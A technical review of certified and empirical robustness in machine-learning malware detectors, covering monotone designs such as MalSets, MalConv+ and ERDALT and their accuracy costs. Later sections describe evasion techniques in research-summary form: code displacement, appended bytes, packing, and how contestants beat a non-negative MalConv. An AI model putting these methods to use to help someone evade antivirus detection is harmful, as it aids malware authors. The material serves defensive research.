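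| Swap "write" and "remove" | No | Yes | Yes |

For the two patterns with gaps, only the result in the first row is guaranteed. Where they survive another kind of change, that change happened to miss the calls they depend on.

Canali, Lanzi and colleagues (2012), in *A Quantitative Study of Accuracy in System Call-Based Malware Detection*, compared patterns of both kinds and "bags" of calls that may occur in any order. They collected patterns that occurred in malware but not in the benign training traces, and flagged a program if it matched at least a chosen number of them. With bags or subsequences as the patterns, such a detector is robust to insertion because inserted calls can only add matches.

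Some detectors used plain system calls as the elements, and others used broader actions, such as reading a file, combined with arguments, such as the file's name. The table shows how much malware the best detector of each type caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of benign applications.

| Type of pattern | Survives insertion | Plain system calls | Actions with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive elements | No | 4.1% | 45.9% |
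| In order, gaps allowed | Yes | No figure | 99.2% |
| Any order | Yes | 12.8% | 97.3% |

The figure is probably missing because of the problem with long benign traces. If benign programs contain nearly every short subsequence of system calls, few patterns occur only in malware. When the elements included the calls' arguments, which make them much rarer, the patterns that tolerate insertion did far better than consecutive ones.

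This is encouraging, but the malware ran in a sandbox while most of the benign traces came from people's own computers, so some of the accuracy may come from the difference in environment. Canali and colleagues tried to remove this effect by discarding patterns that also matched 36 benign programs run in the sandbox. They did not test any attacks, and the guarantee does not cover substitutions, such as changing a file name in an argument.

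### Why unlimited insertion and deletion leave nothing to detect

If the attacker can delete as well as insert without limit, they can turn any sequence x into any sequence y by deleting all of x and inserting all of y. A robust detector that flags one sequence must therefore flag them all, so the only robust detectors are the one that flags everything and the one that flags nothing.

An earlier framework has the same extreme case. In *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues compare programs after discarding any details an attacker's changes might affect. They point out that a detector that discards all information is immune to every change but reports every program as infected.

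Similar arguments show what a robust detector can still use when other kinds of change are unlimited.

| Unlimited changes | What the verdict can depend on |
|---|---|
| Insertion | Whether the trace contains a subsequence from a finite list |
| Reordering | How many times each call occurs |
| Substitution | The number of calls in the trace |
| Insertion and reordering | Whether the counts of each call reach one of a finite list of minimums |
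| Insertion and substitution | Whether the number of calls reaches a threshold |
| Insertion and deletion | Nothing |

No real attacker has the freedom described in the last row, because a program that has lost all its malicious calls is no longer malware. But a threat model defined only by sequence edits cannot specify which calls the malware needs. A guarantee against general edits therefore has to limit how many edits the attacker can make or which ones.

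Even with a cap on the number of edits, the guarantee cannot hold at every input. A chain of single edits connects any flagged sequence to any unflagged one, as Wang and colleagues observe for transformations in general, so somewhere in the chain a flagged sequence is one edit away from an unflagged one. Any detector that flags some inputs but not others therefore has flagged inputs with a certified radius of zero. A guarantee against unlimited insertion can cover every flagged input because the attacker can only add to a sequence.

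### Merging interchangeable calls

Attackers can often replace one function with another that does the same job. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of CreateFile and CreateFileEx. Replacing one with the other lowers the count of the function replaced, so the separate counts are not monotone, but their sum doesn't change. They use this idea in ERDALT, a detector that learns such combinations of counts from examples of attacks.

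Wang and colleagues describe a general method called normalize-and-predict. It groups together all inputs that the attacker can turn into one another, chooses one representative for each group, and trains and runs the classifier only on the representatives. All variants of a program then get the same verdict, whatever the classifier has learned.

For traces, this means replacing each call in a trace x with a symbol for its group of interchangeable calls, which gives the merged trace π(x). An attacker who can insert calls and make replacements within groups can turn x into y exactly when π(x) ≼ π(y). All the results for insertion alone therefore apply to merged traces, and a robust detector is again a finite list of forbidden subsequences, written in the merged symbols. If "write" and "append" share the symbol "save", the pattern (read, encrypt, save) still matches after the substitution that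 evaded (read, encrypt, write) in the table.

Higman's lemma also covers alphabets in which some symbols can replace others but not the reverse, so the list of patterns stays finite. Mathematicians call an ordering with this finiteness property a well-quasi-order. *PTL-separability and closures for WQOs on words* (2018) notes that in any such ordering, finitely many elements generate each upward-closed set.

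Wang and colleagues tested merging on a detector that reads which functions a Windows program uses, but not their order. They sorted 22,761 functions into about 2,000 groups using four naming rules. One rule treats functions as equivalent if their names differ only by the suffix "Ex". They handled additions with adversarial training (training on attacked samples), so the guarantee covers only replacements.

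The attacks combined additions with replacements. An undefended detector missed 6.2% of malware before the attacks and effectively all of it afterwards. A detector trained to resist only additions missed 6.4% before and 76% or 90% afterwards, depending on the attack. With both merging and adversarial training, the share missed rose only from 5.0% to 5.5%. Adversarial training without merging did nearly as well against the attack used in training, but the detector missed 27.9% under an attack not used in training. The detector with merging wrongly flagged 11.9% of benign programs, compared with 10.0% for the undefended one.

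Merging loses any difference between the calls it combines. If malware usually calls "append" where benign programs call "write", the detector can no longer use that clue. The detector has to give every group C of merged inputs a single label, so the best accuracy it can reach is

Σ_C max_ℓ Pr(x is in C and has label ℓ).

Wang and colleagues prove that when replacements work in both directions, merging does not lower the best achievable robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector labels correctly both with and without an attack. An attacker could already remove any clue that merging discards, so the detector could not have relied on it.

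That argument fails for changes that work in only one direction. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a rare input, 2% of the total, can turn into either of two common inputs, which make up 49% each and have different labels. A detector that merges all three gets about half of the inputs wrong, while one that keeps them apart has a robust accuracy of 98%. Insertion also works in only one direction, and it can turn the empty trace into any other trace, so merging traces related by insertion would put every trace in the same group. A guarantee against insertion therefore requires monotonicity instead of the merging that suits replacements.

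Merging also covers only the replacements that someone has listed. It doesn't cover replacing one call with two that together have the same effect, unless the detector handles that case separately. Merging too much keeps the guarantee valid but discards more evidence. For example, "append" is equivalent to "write" only when the file is empty, but merging them hides the difference in every trace.

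### Ignoring the order of independent calls

Dalla Preda and colleagues call two instructions independent if running them in either order leaves the program in the same state. An attacker can swap such instructions without changing what the malware does.

*1-Safe Petri nets and special cube complexes* (2018) gives the standard formal treatment, in which an independence relation is a symmetric set of pairs of different letters. Two sequences are equivalent if repeated swaps of adjacent independent letters turn one into the other. Mathematicians call each equivalence class a Mazurkiewicz trace, which is different from a trace of system calls. A detector that gives all members of a class the same verdict tolerates any number of these swaps.

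In the toy trace, once the program has read the document into memory, it can remove the original before or after it encrypts the contents and writes them out. If "remove" is independent of both "encrypt" and "write", the class has three members:

- open, read, encrypt, write, remove
- open, read, encrypt, remove, write
- open, read, remove, encrypt, write

A detector that forbids only (encrypt, remove) misses the third. Adding (remove, encrypt) to the list closes the gap.

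The same repair works for any list of forbidden subsequences. For each pattern, the defender adds every version that the permitted swaps can produce. Suppose an attacker swaps two adjacent calls in a trace that contains a match. If at most one of the calls belongs to the match, the match survives. If both do, they are also adjacent in the pattern, so the swapped pattern is already on the list. The list stays finite because each pattern has finitely many orderings. The detector then tolerates any number of insertions and swaps of independent calls, in any combination.

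The detector can no longer use the order of independent calls as evidence. If its list includes both (encrypt, remove) and (remove, encrypt), it also flags a harmless program that removes a temporary file and later encrypts a document. If every pair of calls were independent, the detector could use only how many times each call occurs.

Choosing the independence relation is difficult because whether two calls are independent usually depends on their arguments. A program can write to one file and remove another in either order, but the order matters when both calls act on the same file. If a trace records only the names of the calls, the defender has to treat "write" and "remove" as either always independent or never independent. Treating them as always independent covers every swap the attacker could make, but the detector can no longer use their order, even where it matters. Treating them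 as never independent lets the detector use the order, but the attacker can still evade it by swapping the two calls whenever they act on different files.

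## Monotone malware detectors: designs, results and cost

A detector that withstands unlimited insertion must give monotone verdicts, but the proof of this doesn't show which evidence to use or how to weigh it. Researchers have worked that out by training monotone detectors on ordinary malware collections and comparing them with unconstrained ones. Most of the monotone detectors use a set of features, such as the functions a program imports, because insertions can only add to a set.

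### Boosted trees on features that are hard to remove

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Whenever a tree splits programs by whether they have a feature, the training software bounds the outputs on both sides of the split so that having the feature never lowers the score.

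This constraint offers no protection if attackers can easily remove the features. Incer and colleagues therefore kept eight of the 13 feature categories in an existing detector, those that attackers could easily change in only one direction. For example, an attacker can easily make a program open an extra file, but would find it harder to stop the program opening a file it needs.

They had to rework several features to fit this rule. They replaced the number of files opened with a series of yes-or-no features (at least 1, at least 2, at least 4 and so on), so extra operations can only switch more of these on. They also reversed the digital signature features, so that each is on when the program lacks a particular trusted company's signature. Malware authors can strip a signature but can hardly obtain Microsoft's. A monotone detector can therefore still use evidence that a program is benign,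 provided that attackers cannot fake it.

Incer and colleagues dropped runs of consecutive API calls as features, suspecting that attackers could break them up with extra calls that do nothing. Some of the features they kept also look fragile. Many record the path of a file that the program opens or writes, and one of the most useful was the path of a file called SAItest.txt. An attacker may be able to rename such a file without changing anything else.

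Incer and colleagues trained each detector on 500,000 antivirus scans from before a given date and tested it on the next 40,000. Averaged over five dates, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware with a false alarm rate of 0.9%, and the monotone one caught 61.9% with a rate of 1.0%. The gap in detection ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. They call the average gap of 13 points the "cost of security", but the monotone detector also had about 100,000 features instead of 200,000, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the missing features.

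They ran no attacks, relying on the guarantee instead. Microsoft later credited their work when it described monotone models of its own.

### Non-negative networks and appended bytes

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, applied the same idea to models that read raw bytes. Their simplest case is a linear detector that flags a file when

w · x + b ≥ 0,

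where x lists which features are present, no weight in w is negative, and b is a negative constant. A feature can then push the score towards malware or have no effect. To train such a model, the software resets any negative weight to zero after each step.

They built one linear detector on runs of six consecutive bytes. When its weights could be negative, appending the 41 most benign-looking runs got every malicious file past it. Appending had no effect once the weights were constrained to be non-negative. They also repeated Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the filter. Adding seven words got all spam past a filter trained on one collection of email, and four words were enough for a filter trained on another. Non-negative weights stopped this attack completely.

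Fleshman and colleagues mainly studied MalConv. It keeps maxima over windows of bytes, and appending new windows cannot lower them, so its score cannot fall if its final layer has no negative weights. They attacked 1,000 malicious files by appending an unused section filled with bytes chosen to look benign. Of these files, 95.4% evaded the ordinary MalConv, but only 0.6% evaded the non-negative version, MalConv+.

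In theory, the second figure should have been zero. But the network had learned to treat the padding after short files as slightly malicious, probably because malware files in the training data were smaller on average. Appending a section replaces some of the padding, which removes that evidence. The attack therefore removed part of the detector's input as well as adding to it. Random bytes worked just as well as chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the padding symbol's learned vector at zero so that it carries no evidence.

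### Insertion in the middle of a file

Fleshman and colleagues write that their approach "should still work" if an attacker inserts content between functions instead of at the end. They did not test this, and the argument from maxima does not support it, because an insertion in the middle of a file can change the contents of every later 500-byte window.

Suppose a detector cuts the toy trace into windows of two calls, (open, read), (encrypt, write) and (remove), and flags any trace that contains the window (encrypt, write). Appending calls to the end doesn't change that window. Adding one request for the time at the front changes the windows to (time, open), (read, encrypt) and (write, remove), so the detector misses the trace. Adding two requests shifts the original calls by a whole window, so (encrypt, write) reappears.

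For MalConv+, the guarantee holds if the attacker inserts a multiple of 500 bytes at a boundary between windows and nothing gets pushed past the length limit. Inserting any other number of bytes changes every later window. The score may not fall, because the new windows may trigger the same filters. But the proof no longer applies once an insertion changes any of the windows that determine the verdict. There are at most 128 of these, according to *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*.

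Sliding the window one byte at a time would reduce the damage but not restore the guarantee, because one insertion could still break up to 499 windows. The detector built on six-byte runs has the same weakness, since each insertion could break up to five runs.

*Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) shows that this kind of insertion is practical. Its attacks extend a header at the start of a Windows program or shift the contents of its first section, while keeping the program working. The guarantee for non-negative networks on raw bytes therefore covers appended material, provided the padding problem is fixed, but not insertion in general.

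Even appending a section changes a few bytes in the file's header and replaces any padding in the last window. The 0.6% result suggests that these side effects rarely matter, but the proof does not cover them.

### How MalSets scores an app

MalSets, which Herzog and colleagues introduced in November 2026, avoids the problem of position because its input is a set. The set contains the text strings that a standard tool extracts from an Android app, such as the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls. A typical app has about 200 strings.

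Earlier detectors looked up each string in a fixed list and ignored strings that were not on it. In the test period, a list of 10,000 strings covered a median of only 27% of an app's strings, and 85% of the distinct strings had never appeared in the training year. MalSets scores an app S in four steps.

1. A general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI turns each string s into a list of 3,072 numbers, e(s). It can do this for strings that nobody had seen during training.
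2. A small neural network φ turns each of these lists into 200 numbers, called channels. It processes every string separately.
3. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each channel: rⱼ(S) = max over s in S of φⱼ(e(s)).
4. A final layer, called the head, computes the malware score f(S) = w · r(S) + b, in which every weight in w is positive.

Suppose an attacker adds a set of strings o. The original strings keep their channel values because φ processes each one separately. The new maximum in each channel is therefore the larger of two old ones,

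rⱼ(S ∪ o) = max(rⱼ(S), rⱼ(o)) ≥ rⱼ(S).

Since the weights are positive, the score changes by

f(S ∪ o) − f(S) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, rⱼ(o) − rⱼ(S)) ≥ 0,

so f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S). The proof places no restriction on φ or on the text encoder. Only the head needs a constraint.

Sum pooling, which adds up the values in each channel, does not give this guarantee. Suppose a detector has two channels, each with weight 1, and flags scores of at least 3.5. A string for sending text messages has the values (3, 1), so an app with only that string scores 4 and is flagged. If the attacker adds a string for drawing maps, with the values (−2, 1), the score falls to 3 and the detector no longer flags the app.

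| Pooling | Channels before | Score before | Channels after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| Max | (3, 1) | 4 | (3, 1) | 4 |

With sum pooling, the detector now misses the app because of the negative value. MalSets replaces negative channel values with zero, so sum pooling would also be monotone there, and Herzog and colleagues confirmed that no attack evaded such a version. It was somewhat less accurate, with an F1 score of 36.3 against 38.4 for max pooling. One likely reason is that many small suspicion scores can add up in a large benign app, whereas the maximum doesn't grow merely because there are more strings.

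Max pooling isn't sufficient on its own either, since an attacker can still raise channels that an unconstrained head counts as benign.

Constraining only the last layer is also inadequate in an ordinary neural network, because added features can lower the signals that reach that layer. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that non-negative inputs and weights at the last layer are sufficient. This is true of MalConv because of its max pooling, but not of networks in general. Herzog and colleagues tried a non-negative last layer on DeepDrebin, a 2017 neural network that reads a fixed list of features, and the strongest attack still evaded it every time. Making all the weights non-negative stopped the attacks but reduced the F1 score from 37.5 to 13.1.

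### MalSets under attack

The evaluation used 224,965 apps from Google Play. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on apps from 2021, tuned it on the first half of 2022 and tested it on the following 30 months. Every month, they updated each detector with correct labels for 400 new apps, mostly the ones it was least sure about.

The five attacks inserted code fragments from benign apps into malware, up to 100 per app. Two chose fragments at random, one of them only from fragments that would change the detector's input. Two others queried the detector and chose fragments using its scores. The last had full access to the model and picked the most effective fragment at each step. Herzog and colleagues worked from a precomputed list of the strings that each fragment adds, so the results are for modified detector inputs, not rebuilt apps.

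The table gives F1 scores without an attack, with malware as the positive class, and the average attack success rate over the test months. DRMD is the most accurate of the earlier detectors. The boosted trees adapt the design of Incer and colleagues to Android.

| Detector | F1 | Random | Random, visible changes only | EvadeDroid (queries) | AdvDroidZero (queries) | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
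| DRMD | 43.6 | 49.2% | 97.0% | 99.9% | 46.3% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 49.5% | 76.8% | 99.4% | 30.2% | 100% |
| MalSets design, unconstrained head | 48.1 | 46.9% | 54.1% | 71.0% | 31.7% | 96.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the proof, so the experiments matter mainly for the F1 scores. MalSets is far more accurate than earlier monotone detectors, and it beat ten of the twelve detectors in Herzog and colleagues' comparison. But its lead over three of those ten is at most 0.3 points, less than the variation between its own training runs. Its F1 score of 38.4 is also low in absolute terms. Only about one app in ten was malware, and apps changed considerably over the test period.

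In another experiment, the detectors could adapt through retraining. The attacker, who had full knowledge, modified all malware from January 2022 onwards, and the modified apps could be among those labelled each month. The unconstrained version of MalSets recovered to an F1 score of 36.7, close to the 38.4 of MalSets itself, although 24.5% of the malware it initially detected still evaded it. When the attacker also made the apps look benign enough to avoid being selected for labelling, the unconstrained version's score fell to 30.3. Monotonicity protects MalSets without retraining. For the unconstrained version, retraining can recover much of the loss, as it did against good-word attacks on spam filters, but a careful attacker can interfere with it.

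MalSets takes a set as input, so it cannot use order, and its guarantee covers only additions. Removing a string that sets the maximum in any channel can lower the score, so Herzog and colleagues' claim that MalSets is also robust to the removal of benign features holds only for strings that set no maximum.

### ERDALT and learned monotone features

In the designs described so far, experts choose features that attackers can only increase. ERDALT, the detector by Gimenez and colleagues, tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. For each example, it subtracts the original file's features from the attacked file's. If an attacker replaces one call to CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx, the counts of these calls might change from (2, 0) to (1, 1), a difference of δ = (−1, 1).

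ERDALT's first layer is a matrix L that combines features linearly. During training, a penalty pushes L towards Lδ ≥ 0 for every difference δ in the examples, so that all the known attacks look like additions. In this case, L could add the two counts together. L can also drop a feature that no combination makes safe. A monotone neural network then classifies L's output.

Suppose an attacker turns program P into P′ by a series of changes whose differences are δ₁, …, δₙ. Because L is linear,

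Lφ(P′) − Lφ(P) = Lδ₁ + … + Lδₙ ≥ 0,

and the monotone network cannot give P′ a lower score than P. The proof needs L to satisfy the condition exactly for every difference that attackers can produce. It also assumes that there are finitely many such differences and that training included them all.

ERDALT learned from 1,033 attacked files, and an attacker may use a change that none of them contained. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust but not certified. The assumption of finitely many differences is also doubtful, because their features include each byte value's share of the file, and the same added content changes those shares by different amounts in different files.

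They tested ERDALT with the eight attacks and 200 malware samples described earlier. The table compares it with versions that lack one or both of its parts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The last column is the share of samples for which every attack failed.

| Neural network | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|
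| Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Learned combinations only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Both (ERDALT) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The monotone network without the learned layer did worse than the ordinary one, and it had no guarantee because attackers could lower its feature values. Adding the learned layer made it much more robust.

Gimenez and colleagues got even better results with a simpler method. They discarded every feature that any of the example attacks had lowered, then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the rest. It had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood every attack. This result is also empirical, and the random forest isn't monotone. The result suggests that most of the benefit against these eight attacks came from avoiding fragile features. ERDALT can also combine fragile features into safer ones, which would matter more against attackers who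 replace calls.

### Monotone detectors for execution logs

The detector built by Incer and colleagues used some features obtained by running the program, but it did not take the execution trace itself as input. Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, working mostly at the security company Kaspersky, built one that does (*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, 2018). Each line of the trace log records an event and its arguments, such as opening a file and the file's name.

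The detector turns the log into a graph that connects each kind of event to the arguments that appear with it. It then looks at groups of events together with all the arguments they share. New log lines can enlarge a group or create another one, but they cannot remove any. The remaining steps are also monotone because they use non-negative weights, max pooling and a monotone classifier. Inserting lines anywhere in the log therefore cannot lower the score.

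Chistyakov and colleagues wanted a monotone detector partly so that it could monitor a program as it runs and stop it as soon as the score crosses a threshold. They trained the models on 2.9 million logs. On complete logs, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.999998 and the best monotone one 0.993811. They then scored each log by its highest-scoring prefix, to match continuous monitoring. The monotone model's result was unchanged, because its score is always highest at the end of the log. The ordinary model's AUC, measured on 1,000 logs, fell to 0.511, where guessing would give 0.5.

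This result is also evidence against classifying every prefix to defend against appended calls, because the ordinary model gave too many benign programs a high score at some point during their run.

Chistyakov and colleagues did not test their detector against attacks, but its guarantee against insertion follows from its design. The graph ignores the order of the log lines, so the detector gives the same result whether a program removed a file before or after encrypting its contents. No published trace detector appears to both use order and have a certificate against unlimited insertion. The patterns with gaps that Canali and colleagues tested in 2012 have the necessary property, but that study measured accuracy, not resistance to attack.

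Max pooling could be adapted to order. A network could process every pair of calls in which one comes before the other, with any number of calls between them, and keep the maximum in each channel:

rⱼ(x) = max over i < k of φⱼ(xᵢ, xₖ).

Inserting calls never removes such a pair from the trace, so a head with non-negative weights would make the detector monotone. With 59 kinds of call, there are at most 3,481 different pairs to process, however long the trace. But long benign traces contain nearly all of these pairs, so a useful detector would probably need the calls' arguments as well.

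### What monotonicity costs

With a monotone detector, adding benign content to a program can never lower its malware score. The table shows how much performance the designs lost compared with unconstrained versions.

| Study | Detector | Measure | Unconstrained | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues | Boosted trees | Malware caught at about 1% false alarms | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | MalConv | Accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
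| Fleshman and colleagues | Six-byte runs | Accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Fleshman and colleagues | Spam filter, 2006 emails | Accuracy | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Chistyakov and colleagues | Execution logs | AUC | 99.9998% | 99.4% |
| Gimenez and colleagues | Neural network, 40 hand-picked features | AUC | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Herzog and colleagues | MalSets | F1 | 48.1 | 38.4 |

Some of the small differences are misleading. For the execution logs, the chance that a benign program outscores a malicious one rose from 2 in a million to about 6 in a thousand. MalConv lost less than 5 points of accuracy, but the share of malware it caught fell from 97.2% to 88.8%. Fleshman and colleagues consider this loss acceptable because security products are generally designed to miss some malware rather than raise false alarms. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative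 Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) starts with a fully monotone network and then relaxes its constraints to regain accuracy. A network that is no longer monotone loses the general guarantee.

Incer and colleagues treat this loss as a necessary trade-off for security, but Herzog and colleagues argue that much of it comes from the choice of features. If a benign app contains every feature of a piece of malware, no monotone detector can flag the malware without also flagging the app. Herzog and colleagues found such an app for 32% of malware when detectors used a list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings and 3% with all strings.

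These percentages show that a short list of features makes the problem worse. But 3% is only a minimum, and the real loss may be larger. A single string that no other app has, such as an unusual web address, is enough to keep an app from being contained in any benign app, but the detector still has to learn that the string is suspicious. MalSets uses all strings and still loses 9.7 points of F1.

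Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets' loss of 20.2% of the unconstrained score is the smallest among the monotone detectors they compared. The monotone version of an older linear detector lost 22.8% of its score, but that was only 6.9 points because it started from 30.5. The linear detector therefore lost fewer points than MalSets, although MalSets is a much better detector.

Constraining only some features is one way to reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) let the defender choose which features must be monotone and add other requirements. For example, features that are cheap to fake may influence borderline verdicts but must not overturn a confident one. A verifier searches for pairs of inputs that break a requirement, the training procedure corrects the classifier, and the two steps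 repeat until the verifier finds none. A detector of spam accounts on Twitter that met five such requirements caught 5.4% less spam and raised false alarms by 0.1%. The loss is modest, but it was measured on spam accounts rather than malware, and the guarantee covers only the changes that the requirements describe.

Another option is to run a monotone and an ordinary detector together. Fleshman and colleagues suggest using the ordinary one until there are signs of an attack and then switching, but an attacker who can evade the ordinary detector without triggering the switch would go undetected. Incer and colleagues instead flag a program if either detector does. In one test, this caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone, with about 1% false alarms. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and adding material could not hide those programs. Only the ordinary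 detector caught the other 17%, so an attacker could still hide them.

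## Attacks that delete, replace or reorder behaviour

A monotone detector's guarantee holds only while the evidence stays in the sequence. Researchers often argue that malware authors can't remove evidence without breaking their programs. *Tarallo*, for instance, limits its attacker to adding calls because deleting or changing the malware's existing calls "would compromise its original functionality".

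This argument depends on treating a recorded call and its effect as the same thing. Malware needs the effect, which it can often get in more than one way. If the program behind the toy trace (open, read, encrypt, write, remove) overwrote the original document instead of creating a new file, it would have nothing to remove. Its trace would be (open, read, encrypt, write), and the victim would still lose the document. A detector that forbids (encrypt, remove) would miss this version.

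Attackers can delete some elements because the malware doesn't need them. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a PDF field that holds the length of an embedded exploit. Many PDF readers don't need the correct value, so attackers can delete the field and evade a classifier that relies on it. Malware can also make a call in a way that the recorder misses, which has the same effect on the detector's input as deleting the call.

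The argument is weaker still against malware writers who can change the source code. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a model, used in a commercial antivirus product, that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox. They retrained it on malware altered to evade detection, and the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. They list malware coders among the possible attackers but exclude source code changes because they consider changes to compiled programs more realistic. A malware writer who rewrites the program, perhaps with a language model's help, can make changes that the retraining did not cover.

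### Moving code inside a file

Even automated tools can remove evidence from a finished program. In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021) attacked byte-level detectors with two techniques that rearrange working code. Both came from research on protecting programs by varying the layout of their code, which makes them harder to exploit.

Displacement (Disp) moves stretches of code to a new part of the file and fills the gaps they leave with instructions that have no net effect. Jumps connect the old and new locations so that the program still runs in the same order. The attacker can choose among many kinds of filler and keeps those that make the file look more benign.

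In-place randomisation leaves the file the same length. It replaces instructions with equivalent ones, changes which processor registers hold which values, and reorders instructions that don't depend on one another.

Lucas and colleagues attacked MalConv and two similar networks with 100 malicious files each. They set the detectors to flag no more than about 0.1% of benign files, made ten attempts per file and counted a file as evading detection if any attempt succeeded. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, in-place randomisation succeeded on at most 52% of files. Disp succeeded on at least 92% against every detector, even when it could add only 1% to the file's size. When it could add up to 5%, it failed on only one file, against one detector.

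When the same changes were made at random, at most four of the 100 files evaded any one detector, even after 200 variants of each file. The networks were therefore robust to random changes to the code, but not to changes chosen to evade them.

An attacker who could see only the detector's scores did almost as well against two of the networks. With this access, Disp succeeded on 95% of files against MalConv, 92% against the second network and 59% against the third.

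Disp also takes the attacker less time than in-place randomisation, averaging 283 seconds per file with full knowledge, compared with 4,424. The score-only version took about 30 times as long. In the earlier work on protecting programs, displacement slowed the programs by less than 1% on average.

The gap between the two techniques suggests that much of Disp's success comes from the filler, because in-place randomisation also destroys the original runs of bytes but has little room to add benign-looking ones. A monotone detector would resist the filler's benign influence, but could still lose the malicious windows that Disp overwrites. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

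Appending chosen bytes to the end of the file worked about as well, succeeding at least 98% of the time with 5% added. But a defender can remove the appended bytes by blanking out the parts of a file that contain no instructions. Disp puts its filler among working code, where it is much harder to blank out.

Lucas and colleagues then used VirusTotal to test commercial products on 95 other malware files and the versions of those files that had evaded the networks. The table shows the median number of engines that flagged a file.

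| Version of the malware | All 68 engines | The 15 that advertise machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 12 |
| Packed with UPX, a popular free packer | 59 | – |
| Random changes | 43 | – |
| Chosen changes | 33–36 | 7–9 |

Random changes caused more than half of the overall drop in detection, probably because some engines use signatures that break easily. Choosing the changes instead of making them at random lowered detection further. One well-known engine missed 85% of the files that one version of the attack produced.

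Disp is a general edit attack on the byte sequence, but it should not help against a detector that reads system-call traces. The researchers designed its changes to keep the system calls and their order the same, and in a sandbox ten modified malware files tried to reach the same hosts, files and functions as before.

Defences against Disp have improved, although the evidence is empirical. In 2021, Lucas and colleagues found that hiding random parts of a file before classifying it helped in some cases, but they expected attackers to adapt. They thought training on attacked files would take too much computation. Lucas, Pai and colleagues did so in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), and found that training against some attacks also protected against others. In the best case, one attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%, according to CPS-VO's project summary,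 *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023).

That method could take 174 days of processor time for a single detector. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues cut the computation by an average of 91%. They trained on files with blocks of altered bytes, which are quick to make because they don't have to run. This training reduced the strongest attack's success rate from as much as 100% to less than 20%, and the detectors still caught over 95% of unmodified malware with a 0.1% false alarm rate. The attacks were Disp, in-place randomisation and appended bytes, so the result doesn't cover a malware author who rewrites the code.

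### Packing

Packing changes far more of the file. A packer compresses or encrypts the program's code and adds a small routine that restores it in memory when the program runs, so nearly all the original bytes disappear from the file. The trace changes much less. The restored program makes its usual calls after those of the unpacking routine, so the change is close to pure insertion.

Packing doesn't always help the attacker. UPX made malware slightly easier to detect in the VirusTotal test. In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) found the same with detectors from a public competition. They packed a sample of malware with UPX and measured how much of it each detector caught before and after packing.

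| Detector | Unpacked | Packed with UPX |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 65.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-negative MalConv | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Boosted trees | 67.2% | 88.1% |

The boosted trees appear to have learned that UPX itself is suspicious. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite a review which concluded that detectors based on static analysis detect packing rather than malice. Packing is a poor sign of malware because developers of harmless software use packers too. In MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an organiser of the contest describes packing the Windows calculator with UPX, after which at least one machine learning engine flagged it.

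A detector that has learned to recognise one packer may not recognise another. Ceschin and colleagues also tried a packer that encrypts the program. Combining it with appended data evaded all three detectors, but some of the malware stopped working. MRG Effitas reports that most antivirus engines can unpack common formats, but that packing is still the leading way to evade static signatures because even a slight change to a packer can defeat the unpacking software.

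Packing leaves so little of the original file intact that neither a certificate for a small number of byte edits nor a guarantee against inserted bytes can cover it. The defender has to recover the original program or watch it run.

### How contestants evaded a non-negative MalConv

In August 2019, contestants in Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* received the code and parameters of three detectors and tried to make 50 malware samples evade them without losing their original functions. One of the detectors was the non-negative version of MalConv, which Fleshman and colleagues had designed to resist added content.

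Contestants evaded it. About 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one detector, according to MRG Effitas. William Fleshman, lead author on the non-negative networks research, was the first to reach the maximum of 150 points, which required evading all three detectors with every sample. Ceschin and colleagues also evaded the detectors in all 150 tests. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* gives another contestant, Jakub Debski, a provisional score of 133.

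The main methods were appending data, adding sections from benign files and packing. Ceschin and colleagues placed each malware file inside a new program that released it at run time, then appended content from ordinary Windows files. The non-negative MalConv gave one of their samples a 75% malware score before these changes and classified it as benign with 99% confidence afterwards.

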